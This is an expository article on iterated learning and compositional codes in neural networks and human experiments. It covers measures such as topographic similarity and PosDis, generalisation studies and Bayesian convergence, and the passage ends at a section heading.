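# Iterated learning and compositional structure in neural networks

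## What iterated learning is and where the idea came from

In iterated learning, each learner picks up a behaviour by observing a previous learner who picked it up the same way. Human language spreads like this, because children learn to talk from people who learned as children themselves. In the late 1990s Simon Kirby, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, and several other researchers began to simulate the process on computers to find out whether repeated learning alone could give a language its structure, or whether natural selection had to build that structure into the human brain. Machine-learning researchers have since applied the procedure to neural networks. They hope that networks which keep relearning a code from incomplete sets of examples will settle on a code with reusable parts, and so handle combinations that never appeared in training.

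A code is a mapping from meanings, such as objects or images, to messages. Researchers usually call a code a language when agents use it to communicate.

### Compositional, holistic and degenerate codes

Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, notes that the phrase "cyan pentagon" never occurs in the books that Google indexes. Any English speaker can still picture one immediately, because they know both words and how English joins an adjective to a noun. Linguists call a language compositional when the meaning of the whole depends in this way on the meanings of the parts and on how they combine.

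Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, illustrate the alternatives with a world of four objects (a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba and bb). A code assigns one message to each object, and two objects may share a message. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible codes, among them these:

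| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code | Degenerate code |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba | aa |
| red box | ba | aa | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab | aa |
| red circle | bb | bb | aa |

In the compositional code, the first letter marks colour (a for blue, b for red) and the second marks shape (a for box, b for circle). Eight of the 256 codes work like this, because there are two choices for which position marks colour, two ways to assign the letters to the colours, and two ways to assign them to the shapes (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

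The holistic code is also unambiguous, since every object has its own message, but its first letter doesn't consistently mark either colour or shape. For example, b begins the messages for both the blue box and the red circle. Ren and colleagues call every unambiguous code holistic if it is not compositional. Of the 24 unambiguous codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), 16 are holistic. The example is a little too small to illustrate the idea fully, because in all 16 one letter still marks one attribute, as the second letter marks shape in the table. With more objects, a code can have no consistent parts, and a learner then has to memorise each message separately.

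Four codes are fully degenerate, meaning that they use the same message for every object. The remaining 228 are less ambiguous. One of them uses aa for both blue objects and bb for both red ones, so it conveys colour but not shape.

The difference between these codes matters when a learner meets something new. In the lecture slides *Simulating Language*, Kirby asks students to supply a missing word. Nobody could guess that sotuga comes after copiro, nelupi and saroka, but neluda is easy to guess after copiro, neluro and copida because the beginnings and endings recur. In the same way, a learner of the compositional code in the table can work out the message for the red circle after seeing the other three objects. (With only four messages, a learner of the holistic code could also work it out by elimination, if it knew that no two objects share a message.) Elimination doesn't help in a bigger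 world. With ten colours and ten shapes there are 100 objects, so a holistic code consists of 100 separate facts. A compositional code consists of only 20 parts. Ten well-chosen examples contain every part once, though the learner needs a few more to find out which parts go with colour and which with shape.

### One generation, and the bottleneck

In each generation of the chain, a teacher shows a new pupil a set of meanings paired with messages. The pupil learns from these pairs and, in many versions of the procedure, uses the code to communicate with a partner. It then produces its own messages, which become the teaching material for the next pupil. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) describe the same cycle with a tutor and a naïve pupil, who becomes the next tutor.

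The cycle is more than copying because the teaching set is incomplete. Perkins (2021), in *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks*, writes the code as a function G from a set of meanings M to a set of utterances. In each generation, the teacher labels only a subset of M, and the pupil must work out utterances for all the other meanings from those examples. The term "transmission bottleneck" originally referred to this limit, but neural network researchers also use it for other limits, such as a small number of training steps.

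A holistic code loses every unseen pair at such a bottleneck, because the pupil cannot work out a message it was never shown. Kirby, in *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*, measured this loss in a simulated world of 100 objects, where each pupil observed 50 utterances about objects picked at random. Under a holistic code, the share of objects that an agent could name fell from 100% to 45% after one generation, 22% after two and zero by the eighth. Under a compositional code with eight attributes of two values each, the share stayed at 100% throughout.

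The comparison somewhat overstates the compositional code's advantage. Kirby assumed that a pupil needs to meet each part only once and always divides a message correctly, but acknowledged that more realistic learners would need more data and would make mistakes. The agents in this simulation also stayed silent about objects they could not name. In most versions of iterated learning, the pupil has to produce a message for every meaning, so it guesses the ones it has not learned, and these guesses change the code. Some messages in a random code will, by chance, resemble each other in a way that matches their meanings. A pupil that notices the resemblance extends it to objects it has not seen, so the next pupil sees more evidence for the pattern.

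### From simulated grammars to chains of people

Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, presented an early and influential simulation of this kind. An initially unstructured code changed a good deal as it passed down the chain, even though the simulation included no biological evolution and no reward for communicating well. The agents were small programs that induced grammars. As Perkins describes the set-up, each meaning had two attributes, each with five or ten possible values, which gave 25 or 100 meanings, and the first code paired these with random strings of letters. When a pupil met a pair its grammar did not cover, it added a rule for that pair, then merged rules wherever a smaller set would still account for everything it had seen.

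In one of the evolved codes, the five messages for the first value of one attribute were qda, qr, qa, qu and qp, and those for the third value were lda, lr, la, lu and lp. The q and l stand for those two values, and the endings stand for values of the second attribute, so ten parts (five beginnings and five endings) cover all 25 meanings.

Some of this result may have come from the merging rules, which Kirby wrote by hand, rather than from the chain. Kirby takes this objection seriously in a later review. He replies that other simulations, some with neural networks and some with agents that stored examples, produced similar results, and that the outcome also depended on how much of the code each pupil saw. This reply is fair but incomplete. In *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) point out that the learners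 in many of the early models also had a bias towards giving each meaning its own message. When Brighton, Smith and Kirby removed that bias in 2005, the simulated codes became degenerate.

Derek Bickerton, a linguist outside this research, also criticized the simulations. He compared them to looking for lost car keys under the street lamps, meaning that researchers were modelling what was easy to model. In response, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) used human participants instead of computer programs in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*.

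The researchers told university students that they would be learning an "alien" language. It had words for 27 pictures, each showing a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The initial words were random strings of two to four syllables. Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their words, seeing every pair six times, and then had to type a word for all 27. These answers, split at random into new sets of 14 and 13, became the language for the next student. The researchers ran two experiments, each with four chains of ten people. The participants were trying to copy the language they had been taught, and none guessed that their answers would go to anyone else. Many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

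In the first experiment the languages became much easier to copy. The average error between one generation and the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.75 over the chain, and in some chains the last students gave the same word as their predecessor for all 27 pictures after seeing only 14. Copying became easier because the languages lost words. All four chains began with 27 different words, and they ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4. The remaining words were used systematically. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean everything that moved horizontally and *poi* everything that spiralled, while the words for bouncing objects depended on shape. A student can learn such a system from half the pictures, but its words can't single out a red square.

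The second experiment added one step. Before each student began, the researchers checked the 14 pairs, and wherever several pictures shared a word, they kept one picture at random and moved the rest to the unseen set. Students therefore never saw an ambiguous word, and ambiguities were unlikely to be passed on. The chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 different words, and some of the languages had developed internal structure. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, analyse one in which *ne-* meant black and *la-* blue, *-ho-* meant circle and *-ki-* triangle, and *-plo* meant bouncing and *-pilu* spiralling, so a black bouncing circle was a *nehoplo*.

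With twelve words for 27 pictures, the languages were still quite ambiguous, so the filter had pushed them only partway towards compositional structure. The researchers tracked the change by correlating the distances between words with the distances between their meanings, a measure later called topographic similarity. It rose in both experiments, so it does not by itself distinguish an expressive language from an orderly but ambiguous one.

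One objection is that the English-speaking students imposed English on the material. Kirby, Cornish and Smith reply that both experiments should then have produced the same kind of language, since the students had the same background and instructions in each and only the hidden filter differed. This seems to show that the chain matters, but it doesn't show whether learners without human habits of mind would do the same.

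### Transmission and communication together

The filter was an artificial stand-in for the fact that people use language to be understood. Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with actual communication in a 2015 article, *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. In the new chain, a pair of people learned a language and used it to communicate with each other, and the next pair learned from their messages (Tamariz and Kirby, 2016, *The cultural evolution of language*).

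Kirby's lecture slides give the results for three arrangements. When new learners kept arriving but never had to communicate, the languages became degenerate. When the same two people kept communicating and no new learners arrived, the languages were holistic. When new learners kept arriving and had to communicate, compositional languages appeared.

The simulation that Smith and colleagues published two years earlier helps explain the pattern. It uses the same 256 codes as the four-object example. Its agents had a built-in preference for codes with short descriptions. A degenerate code has the shortest description, a compositional code a longer one, and a holistic code the longest. Each pair of agents learned from 20 examples and then interacted for 40 rounds, and in some runs they also tended to avoid ambiguous messages. When each generation had new agents without this tendency, degenerate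 codes took over. When the same two agents stayed throughout and had the tendency, they kept the holistic code they started with. When each generation had new agents with the tendency, compositional codes dominated. Smith and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compressibility, which matters when new agents learn the code, and expressivity, which matters for communication.

Two details are easy to miss. The simulated pairs without new learners did not invent a holistic code. They started with one and had no reason to give it up. That communication alone leaves a code holistic is also no general law: an article in the journal *Cognition*, *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (2019), makes the opposite case in its title. (Readers who compare the papers will also find that Smith and colleagues count four compositional codes where Ren and colleagues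 count eight. The earlier simulation required the first letter to express the first attribute, so it classed codes with the letters the other way round as holistic.)

### Why machine-learning researchers took up the idea

Most experiments on communication between neural networks use a reference game. One network, the speaker, sees a target object and sends a message made of symbols. Another network, the listener, receives the message and has to pick the target from several candidate objects. If the listener chooses correctly, both networks receive a reward. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the networks have to develop a code as they play.

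Ambiguous codes earn less reward in the game, and with a degenerate code the listener can only guess. But a compositional code earns no more than a holistic one, because the listener can identify the target perfectly with either as long as every object has come up in training. In the four-object world, all 24 unambiguous codes earn the full reward, and only 8 of them are compositional.

That proportion shrinks quickly. Suppose objects have two attributes with *v* values each, and messages consist of two letters from an alphabet of *v*. Ren and colleagues' counting formulas then give (*v*²)! unambiguous codes, of which 2 × (*v*!)² are compositional. For three values, that is 72 codes out of 362,880, or one in 5,040. For eight values, as in their experiments, it is about one in 4 × 10⁷⁹. These figures are not the odds of success, because networks do not pick codes at random, but they show how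 little the reward alone narrows the choice.

Experiments support this. Perkins cites a 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues in which networks solved a reference game with more than 98% accuracy, but the topographic similarity of their codes was only 0.16 to 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match between the distances among meanings and the distances among messages. Ren and colleagues report that tight limits on message length and vocabulary can help, but networks trained only to communicate usually end up with codes that work and have little compositional structure. Such a code helps little with a combination of attributes that the speaker and listener have never discussed.

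This is close to what Kirby and colleagues found with people, whose holistic codes stayed holistic when they communicated without new learners. New learners may therefore be what is missing, and a researcher can easily create one by replacing a neural network's trained weights with random ones. But Ren and colleagues observe that the human participants favoured compositional languages because human brains favour structure, and neural networks might not share that preference. Before building a chain of networks, they therefore had to check whether a network learns a compositional code faster than a holistic one.

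## How to measure whether a code is compositional

The structure of Kirby's evolved code is easy to see because the code combines five beginnings with five endings. Neural networks seldom produce codes this regular, so researchers rely on numerical scores. Each score measures one sign of compositional structure and misses others. The four-object world is small enough that we can show this by hand.

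### Topographic similarity

The most widely used score is the one that Kirby, Cornish and Smith applied to their students' languages. It rests on the idea that in a compositional code, objects that have a lot in common should have messages that have a lot in common:

topographic similarity = correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(mᵢ, mⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ is an object, mᵢ is its message and d is a distance. Papers use different distances. Perkins uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of places where two items differ. Ren and colleagues use negative cosine similarity for objects and Levenshtein distance for messages. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. Many papers compute Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, instead of Pearson's, which compares the numbers themselves.

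The table gives Hamming distances for the compositional and holistic codes introduced earlier.

| Pair of objects | Distance between objects | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | aa, ba: 1 | ba, aa: 1 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | aa, ab: 1 | ba, ab: 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | aa, bb: 2 | ba, bb: 1 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | ba, ab: 2 | aa, ab: 1 |
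| red box, red circle | 1 | ba, bb: 1 | aa, bb: 2 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | ab, bb: 1 | ab, bb: 1 |

For the compositional code, the message distances equal the object distances in every row, so the correlation is 1. For the holistic code, both lists of distances average 4/3, so each 1 is 1/3 below the average and each 2 is 2/3 above it. The products of the two deviations in each row add up to 1/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 + 1/9 = −2/3. The squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so Pearson's correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5.

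Ren and colleagues print 0.5 for this code, but all 16 holistic codes score −0.5, so the printed figure is probably missing a minus sign. Their choice of distances doesn't explain the difference, because Levenshtein and Hamming distances agree for all these messages and negative cosine similarity rises in step with the number of differing attributes. Spearman's correlation also gives −0.5. A reversed sign convention doesn't explain it either, since it would turn the compositional code's 1 into −1.

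The sign matters when ambiguous codes enter the comparison. Take the code that uses aa for both blue objects and bb for both red ones. Its message distances, in the order of the table, are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 2, and the correlation is 0.5. A code that can't express shape at all therefore outscores every holistic code, although the holistic codes identify all four objects. Ren and colleagues warn that this can happen. (A fully degenerate code has no score, because its message distances are all zero.)

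A low score is also hard to interpret. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and free word order lower topographic similarity even in a compositional language, because they allow similar meanings to have quite different messages. For this reason, *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of codes shaped by people and by language models, reports several other scores. Human languages also score well below 1. In a comparison of verb inflections, *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) places a neural code with a score of 0.507 within the range of natural languages.

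### Scores for single positions and symbols

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two scores that look for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement, or PosDis, is high when each position in the message carries information about one attribute only:

PosDis = (1/L) × Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

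L is the message length and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the symbol gives about an attribute. For each position, a₁ is the attribute the symbol gives the most information about, and a₂ is the attribute it gives the second most about. H is the entropy of the position, which measures how much its symbol varies. The calculation leaves out positions where the symbol never varies.

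BosDis (for "bag of symbols") replaces the symbol in position j with nⱼ, the number of times the j-th vocabulary symbol occurs anywhere in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

Other researchers have changed the PosDis formula but kept the name. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) divides by I(sⱼ; a₁) instead of H(sⱼ). Suppose a position has one bit of entropy, carries 0.1 bits of information about colour and is otherwise noise. It contributes 0.1 to the original score and almost 1 to Kaszyński's, so the two scores are not comparable.

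A third score comes from a line of iterated learning models, published between 2024 and 2026, in which each agent is an autoencoder, a network that turns a meaning into a message and back. Meanings and messages are both strings of n bits. As De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, the researcher finds, for each meaning bit, the message bit that leaves the least uncertainty about it:

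compositionality = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the remaining uncertainty (the conditional entropy), which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no information. If several meaning bits have the same best message bit, the one with the closest match keeps its hᵢ and the others are given a value of 1. De Ponte and colleagues also measure expressivity, which is the number of distinct messages in use divided by the number possible, and stability, which is the share of meanings for which the pupil uses exactly the same message as the tutor.

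Applied to the four-object world, the formulas give these results:

| Measure | Compositional code | Holistic code | aa for blue, bb for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| PosDis | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BosDis | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Conditional-entropy score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expressivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The ambiguous code has a PosDis of 1 because both of its letters mark only colour, and the formula doesn't require any position to mark shape. The compositional code has a BosDis of 0 because a means blue in the first position and box in the second, so the number of a's gives as much information about colour as about shape. If the shapes had their own letters, its BosDis would be 1. The holistic code scores 0.5 on two of the measures because its second letter marks shape.

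The measures also give conflicting results for larger codes. Chaabouni and colleagues built a miniature language in which the first two letters together mark one attribute and the third marks the other. Its PosDis is 1, but its topographic similarity is only 0.82. Two more languages share a topographic similarity of 0.75, although one has a PosDis of 0.79 and a BosDis of 0.13, and the other has a PosDis of 0.43 and a BosDis of 1. Across all the codes their networks developed, the correlation between topographic similarity and PosDis was only 0.08. Topographic similarity and BosDis also fell as the number of possible messages grew, so it isn't safe to compare their values between experiments with different message lengths or vocabularies.

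### Chance and collapse

A moderate correlation can arise by chance, and the usual significance test doesn't apply because each object appears in many pairs. A permutation test instead shuffles the messages among the objects many times and checks how often the shuffled code scores as high as the real one. The test is useless in the four-object world because 8 of the 24 ways to assign the four messages score 1. It works well in bigger worlds, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Lazaridou and colleagues applied it in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), and every code scored better than chance (p < 0.01), though the scores were low.

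Topographic similarity can also rise because variety is disappearing. This is mainly a danger when researchers infer the meanings from the system's own output, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) do in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They study language models that learn from their own text. If the output shrinks to a few kinds of situation described in a few set forms, distances between meanings may correlate more easily with distances between forms. Guo and colleagues therefore track the effective rank of the meanings and of the forms, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions along which each varies. If topographic similarity rises while both ranks stay steady, collapse is not the explanation. They also run permutation tests and count distinct forms. The tests alone are not enough, because topographic similarity stayed above chance even after the number of distinct forms had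 fallen by more than half.

### Held-out combinations and blanked positions

A more direct approach is to hold some combinations out of training. The speaker and listener might train on blue triangles and red circles, then communicate about blue circles. Accuracy on such items shows whether the code extends to new cases, but that accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher chooses them. Chaabouni and colleagues held out a random 10% of combinations. Kaszyński removed five cells from a five-by-five grid, one from each row and column, so that every value still appeared in training. Perkins went further, dropping any training item that shared three or more attributes with a held-out one.

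Accuracy on new combinations also depends on the size of the world. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values for each of two attributes, and used 90% of the objects for training. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8%, respectively. The number of training examples was the same, but in the larger worlds each value was paired with a smaller share of the other attribute's values. Low held-out accuracy may therefore reflect sparse coverage of the combinations in training more than a bad code.

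None of these measures shows how the listener uses a message. A researcher can test this by altering one position and checking which attribute the listener gets wrong. Kaszyński, whose networks exchanged messages about physical properties in videos, set one position to zero. Accuracy fell by about 15% on the property that the position encoded and by less than 3% on the others. However, zeroed positions never appeared in the listener's training, so part of such a drop could come from the unfamiliar input. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the symbols in one position across the whole data set.

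They did this to two codes that were both more than 99% accurate on new combinations. In one, with a PosDis of 0.70, shuffling the third position cut accuracy on the first attribute to 1% and left the second at 100%. Shuffling the second position did the reverse. The first position helped with both attributes when the other symbols were ambiguous. In the other code, with a PosDis of 0.05, shuffling any single position cut accuracy on both attributes to between 15% and 31%. The listener needed the whole message to work out either attribute, yet it still handled new combinations.

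### Do compositional codes generalise better?

Chaabouni and colleagues tested 141 combinations of world size, message length and vocabulary. At least one of the three scores correlated significantly with held-out accuracy (p < 0.01) in only four of them, about as many as expected by chance. In one setting, codes with more than 98% held-out accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. However, high PosDis seemed to be enough for generalisation. Held-out accuracy exceeded 80% for 90% of the codes with a PosDis above 0.5, compared with 11% of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5.

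The wide spread of scores is better evidence than the count of settings, because most settings had no more than ten runs. With ten runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level, so the tests would have missed moderate relationships.

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, also challenged the link between compositionality and generalization, by writing the codes themselves and training only the listener. Objects had two attributes with 31 values each. The compositional code used one letter per attribute. In the entangled code, one letter gave the difference between the two values and the other gave their sum (both wrapping round at 31), so neither letter alone revealed either attribute. When the listener had to name the attributes, it got 97% of new combinations right with the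 compositional code and 8% with the entangled one. When it had to output the sum and difference instead, the figures were 6% and 97%.

Compositionality is defined relative to some way of dividing up the meaning, and the second task divides it in the way that suits the entangled code. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that nothing is special about a compositional code apart from its task. They reply that in real life the same parts matter repeatedly, which is why languages have a word for water and not one for "water and the wind is blowing".

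Auersperger and Pecina also argue that testing on a random 10% of combinations is too easy. They made one value appear in only three training examples and tested the networks on its other combinations. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues scored 91% on an ordinary held-out set but 0% on this test. Networks with a different architecture averaged 42%, and no run with both low PosDis and low topographic similarity succeeded. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositional structure is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient, the opposite of the earlier finding.

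"Necessary" is too strong for 40 runs in which every success came from one architecture. Part of the failure also came from the listener's inability to exploit a compositional code. When Auersperger and Pecina gave the original listener a perfectly regular code that they had written by hand, it still averaged only 44% on the rare value.

Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, found a strong link without changing the architecture. They trained 30 pairs of networks on 1% of the possible combinations of six attributes. The correlation with accuracy on new combinations was about 0.8 for topographic similarity but only about 0.3 for PosDis. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.928 for topographic similarity. Training coverage probably explains much of the conflict with Chaabouni and colleagues.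 If networks have seen 90% of a large world, almost any code they develop will extend to the rest, so differences in structure explain little of the difference in accuracy.

The scores themselves may also be flawed. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that Conklin and Smith re-analysed the setting of Chaabouni and colleagues and traced the missing correlation to the use of topographic similarity. Once they allowed for several forms with the same meaning, compositional structure emerged reliably and helped generalisation. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, suggests that the usual scores measure the kind of structure people find natural, while networks can also use regular transformations that people can't follow. *Emergent Communication* (2022) used photographs as inputs and found that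 gains in generalisation were not accompanied by gains in topographic similarity.

Iterated learning can raise topographic similarity while lowering held-out accuracy, as Perkins found in an experiment with chains of networks. In a world of 100,000 meanings, when the networks passed probabilities to each other, topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.28 over five generations, while held-out accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. With discrete symbols and reinforcement learning, topographic similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.28 and accuracy fell from 65% to 45%, though the 65% varied a lot between runs. In a smaller world of 1,089 meanings, both measures improved. Perkins notes that topographic similarity depends only on the speaker, whereas held-out accuracy also depends on the listener. The speaker's messages may have become more regular while the listener interpreted them less regularly.

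### What to report

The following measurements are the minimum for judging whether a chain has produced a compositional code:

- Training accuracy and the number of distinct messages. Without them, an ambiguous code with a perfect PosDis looks like a success.
- Topographic similarity, with the distances, the type of correlation, the message length and the vocabulary size, plus the scores of shuffled codes. Most other papers report this score, but a reader can't compare two values without these details.
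- PosDis with its exact formula, or the conditional-entropy score if meanings and messages are strings of bits. The underlying table of positions and attributes is worth printing too, since it reveals whether any attribute has no position of its own.
- Accuracy on held-out combinations, with the rule for choosing them and the share of all combinations used in training. An easy split can hide real differences between codes.
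- Accuracy on each attribute after shuffling one position at a time, because this is the only check on whether the listener relies on the structure that the other scores find.
- Effective rank of meanings and messages, wherever the meanings come from the system's own output and could collapse along with the messages.
- All of these at every generation, over several runs, next to a control in which no network is reset. Perkins found high variance between runs, and a single final score would have hidden the fall in held-out accuracy.

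## Why repeated relearning favours structured codes

Repeated relearning consistently favours some codes over others only if learners pick up some codes more easily. The usual explanation for the success of compositional codes makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: compositional codes are simple, neural networks learn simple codes faster, and a small advantage becomes large over many generations.

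### Compositional codes are rare but short to describe

The earlier formulas for two attributes extend to any number of attributes, *m*. If each attribute has *v* values and each message has *m* letters from an alphabet of *v*, there are (*v*ᵐ)! one-to-one codes, of which *m*!(*v*!)ᵐ are compositional.

With two attributes of eight values each, there are 64! one-to-one codes, or about 10⁸⁹, and only about 3.3 billion of them are compositional. This rarity makes a compositional code easy to specify. If two people share a numbered list of the compositional codes, one of them can identify a code to the other with 32 bits, whereas an arbitrary one-to-one code takes about 296. A different numbering couldn't shorten most descriptions by much, because there are too few short strings of bits. Fewer than one in a thousand one-to-one codes can have a description more than ten bits shorter than 296.

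The table shows how many bits it takes to pick out one code of each type.

| World | Any one-to-one code | Compositional code | Fully degenerate code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes, 2 values | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 attributes, 3 values | 18.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 attributes, 3 values | 93.1 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 attributes, 8 values | 296.0 | 31.6 | 6.0 |

Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, make this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. For *m* attributes with *v* values each, their main text describes the compositional codes as the group S_v^m ⋊ S_v, where S_k is the set of all orderings of *k* items. The last symbol should be S_m, as in their appendix, because it matches the *m* positions to the *m* attributes. With S_v, the count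 for two attributes of eight values would be about 6.6 × 10¹³ instead of 3.3 billion.

The appendix then gives an upper bound of *v* log₂ *v* + *m* log₂ *m* bits on the complexity of a compositional code. For the same world that is 26 bits, which is too few because it can distinguish only 67 million codes. The first term should be multiplied by *m*, since the accompanying text describes *m* separate lists of letters. The corrected bound is 50 bits, still far below the 384 bits allowed for an arbitrary code, so the conclusion still holds.

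The counting argument leaves out how a network learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, doesn't try descriptions in order of length, and a network has the same number of weights whichever code it learns. Some short codes also aren't compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code of sums and differences, for example, fits on one line. We therefore need experiments to find out which codes networks learn easily.

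### Networks learn structured codes faster

Ren and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020, in a world of 64 objects with two attributes. They taught codes with different topographic similarities to new speakers and, separately, to new listeners, and compared how fast they learned each one. One code was perfectly compositional, with a topographic similarity of 1. They made another by shuffling the same messages among the objects, which lowered the score to 0.21. The remaining codes fell in between and came from different stages of an iterated learning run. Both speakers and listeners learned faster when topographic similarity was higher.

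The comparison between the perfect code and its shuffled version is the most convincing evidence. Both use the same messages, so message length and vocabulary can't explain the difference in learning speed. The codes in between are weaker evidence because networks produced them, so they may have been easy for other networks to learn for reasons unrelated to their structure.

Ren and colleagues attribute the advantage to how training on one example affects the learning of similar ones. Suppose a speaker learns to begin its message for the blue circle with *a*. It also becomes more likely to begin with *a* for the blue box and the red circle, since each shares an attribute with the blue circle. In the compositional code from the four-object world, the message for the blue box begins with *a* but the message for the red circle doesn't, so the training helps the speaker learn the first and hinders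 it on the second. In the holistic code, both messages begin with *b*, so the training hinders the speaker on both.

The difference is larger in the world of 64 objects, where each object shares exactly one attribute with 14 others. In a compositional code, seven of those 14 have messages that start with the same letter as the object's own message. If we assign the 64 two-letter messages at random, the average is 1.6.

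### Stopping early gains structure

The most useful result for anyone running the procedure is that a speaker's messages can be more structured partway through training than the code it is learning. When Ren and colleagues trained a speaker on a poorly structured code, the topographic similarity of its messages started low, rose above that of the code, then fell back to match it.

The spillover between examples probably explains this. Suppose the messages for most blue objects begin with *a*, but the message for the blue star begins with *f*. A half-trained speaker has learned the common pattern and applies it to the blue star too, so its code is more regular than its teacher's. With more training, it learns the exception and copies the teacher's code faithfully.

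If training stops before that point, the exception disappears, because the next speaker never sees a blue star paired with *f*. These mistakes tend to last because later learners find the regular message easy to learn. Later speakers tend to undo mistakes that break a pattern, since those are harder to learn. This asymmetry lets small gains build up over the generations. With a well-chosen amount of training, average topographic similarity rose from 0.575 in the first ten generations to 0.935 in the last ten of 80.

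Ren and colleagues summarise the process as an inequality:

E[ρ(L)] for L drawn from Dᵢ₊₁ ≥ E[ρ(L)] for L drawn from Dᵢ

Dᵢ is the set of object–message pairs that generation *i* learns from, L is a code, ρ is its topographic similarity and E is the average. They derive the inequality by following the average through one generation:

1. The speaker learns from Dᵢ. The average rises, or stays the same if training goes on until the copy is perfect.
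2. The speaker and listener play the game. The average stays the same.
3. The speaker labels objects to produce Dᵢ₊₁. The average stays the same as long as the sample is large enough.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that step 1 does not strictly follow from the learning-speed advantage and holds only for a suitable amount of training. Step 2 assumes that the game favours neither compositional nor holistic codes, because both yield the same reward.

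Equal rewards don't guarantee neutral training, however, as one of their own experiments shows. When the listener entered the game with random weights, the speaker's topographic similarity began to fall as soon as play started. An untrained listener is right mostly by luck, so the rewards probably reinforced arbitrary messages. Training the listener on the speaker's messages before the game prevented the fall. The game also eliminates ambiguous codes, some of which have fairly high scores, which can also lower the average. The inequality is therefore best read as describing a well-tuned run. Even when it holds, it doesn't specify the size of the gains, which could stop well short of a perfect score.

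### Where a chain of Bayesian learners ends up

A more general theory starts from an idealised learner instead of a neural network. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume that each learner begins with a prior, P(h), which gives a probability to every possible code h. They suggest thinking of the prior as a measure of how easily the learner adopts each code, since a code with a higher prior needs less evidence. After seeing data d, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

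P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

These updated probabilities are called the posterior. The learner picks one code at random according to them, then uses it to produce data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner uses code h is its prior probability, P(h), whatever code the chain started with.

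The core of the proof is short. Suppose that a teacher's code comes from the prior, and the teacher uses it to produce data d. The posterior P(h | d) then describes exactly how likely each code is to have been the teacher's. A pupil who picks from the posterior therefore has the same overall chance of ending up with each code as the teacher had, so the pupil's code also follows the prior, and so does every later learner's. If the chain starts somewhere else, the influence of the first code fades while the prior acts again in every generation. This requires that the chain can eventually get from any code to any other and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order. (Statisticians use the same alternation, under the name Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions.)

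Under these assumptions, the amount of data affects only the speed of the change. Learners who see more examples copy their teachers more faithfully and take longer to drift towards the prior, but they still reach it. The final result therefore doesn't depend on a bottleneck, which seems to contradict the simulations that started the field.

Griffiths and Kalish checked this in a simulated world of four meanings and four messages. Compositional codes appeared frequently when the prior gave them half of the total probability, and rarely when it gave them 1%. In both cases their frequencies closely matched the prior, and showing the learners more examples did not change the frequencies.

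### When learners choose the most probable code

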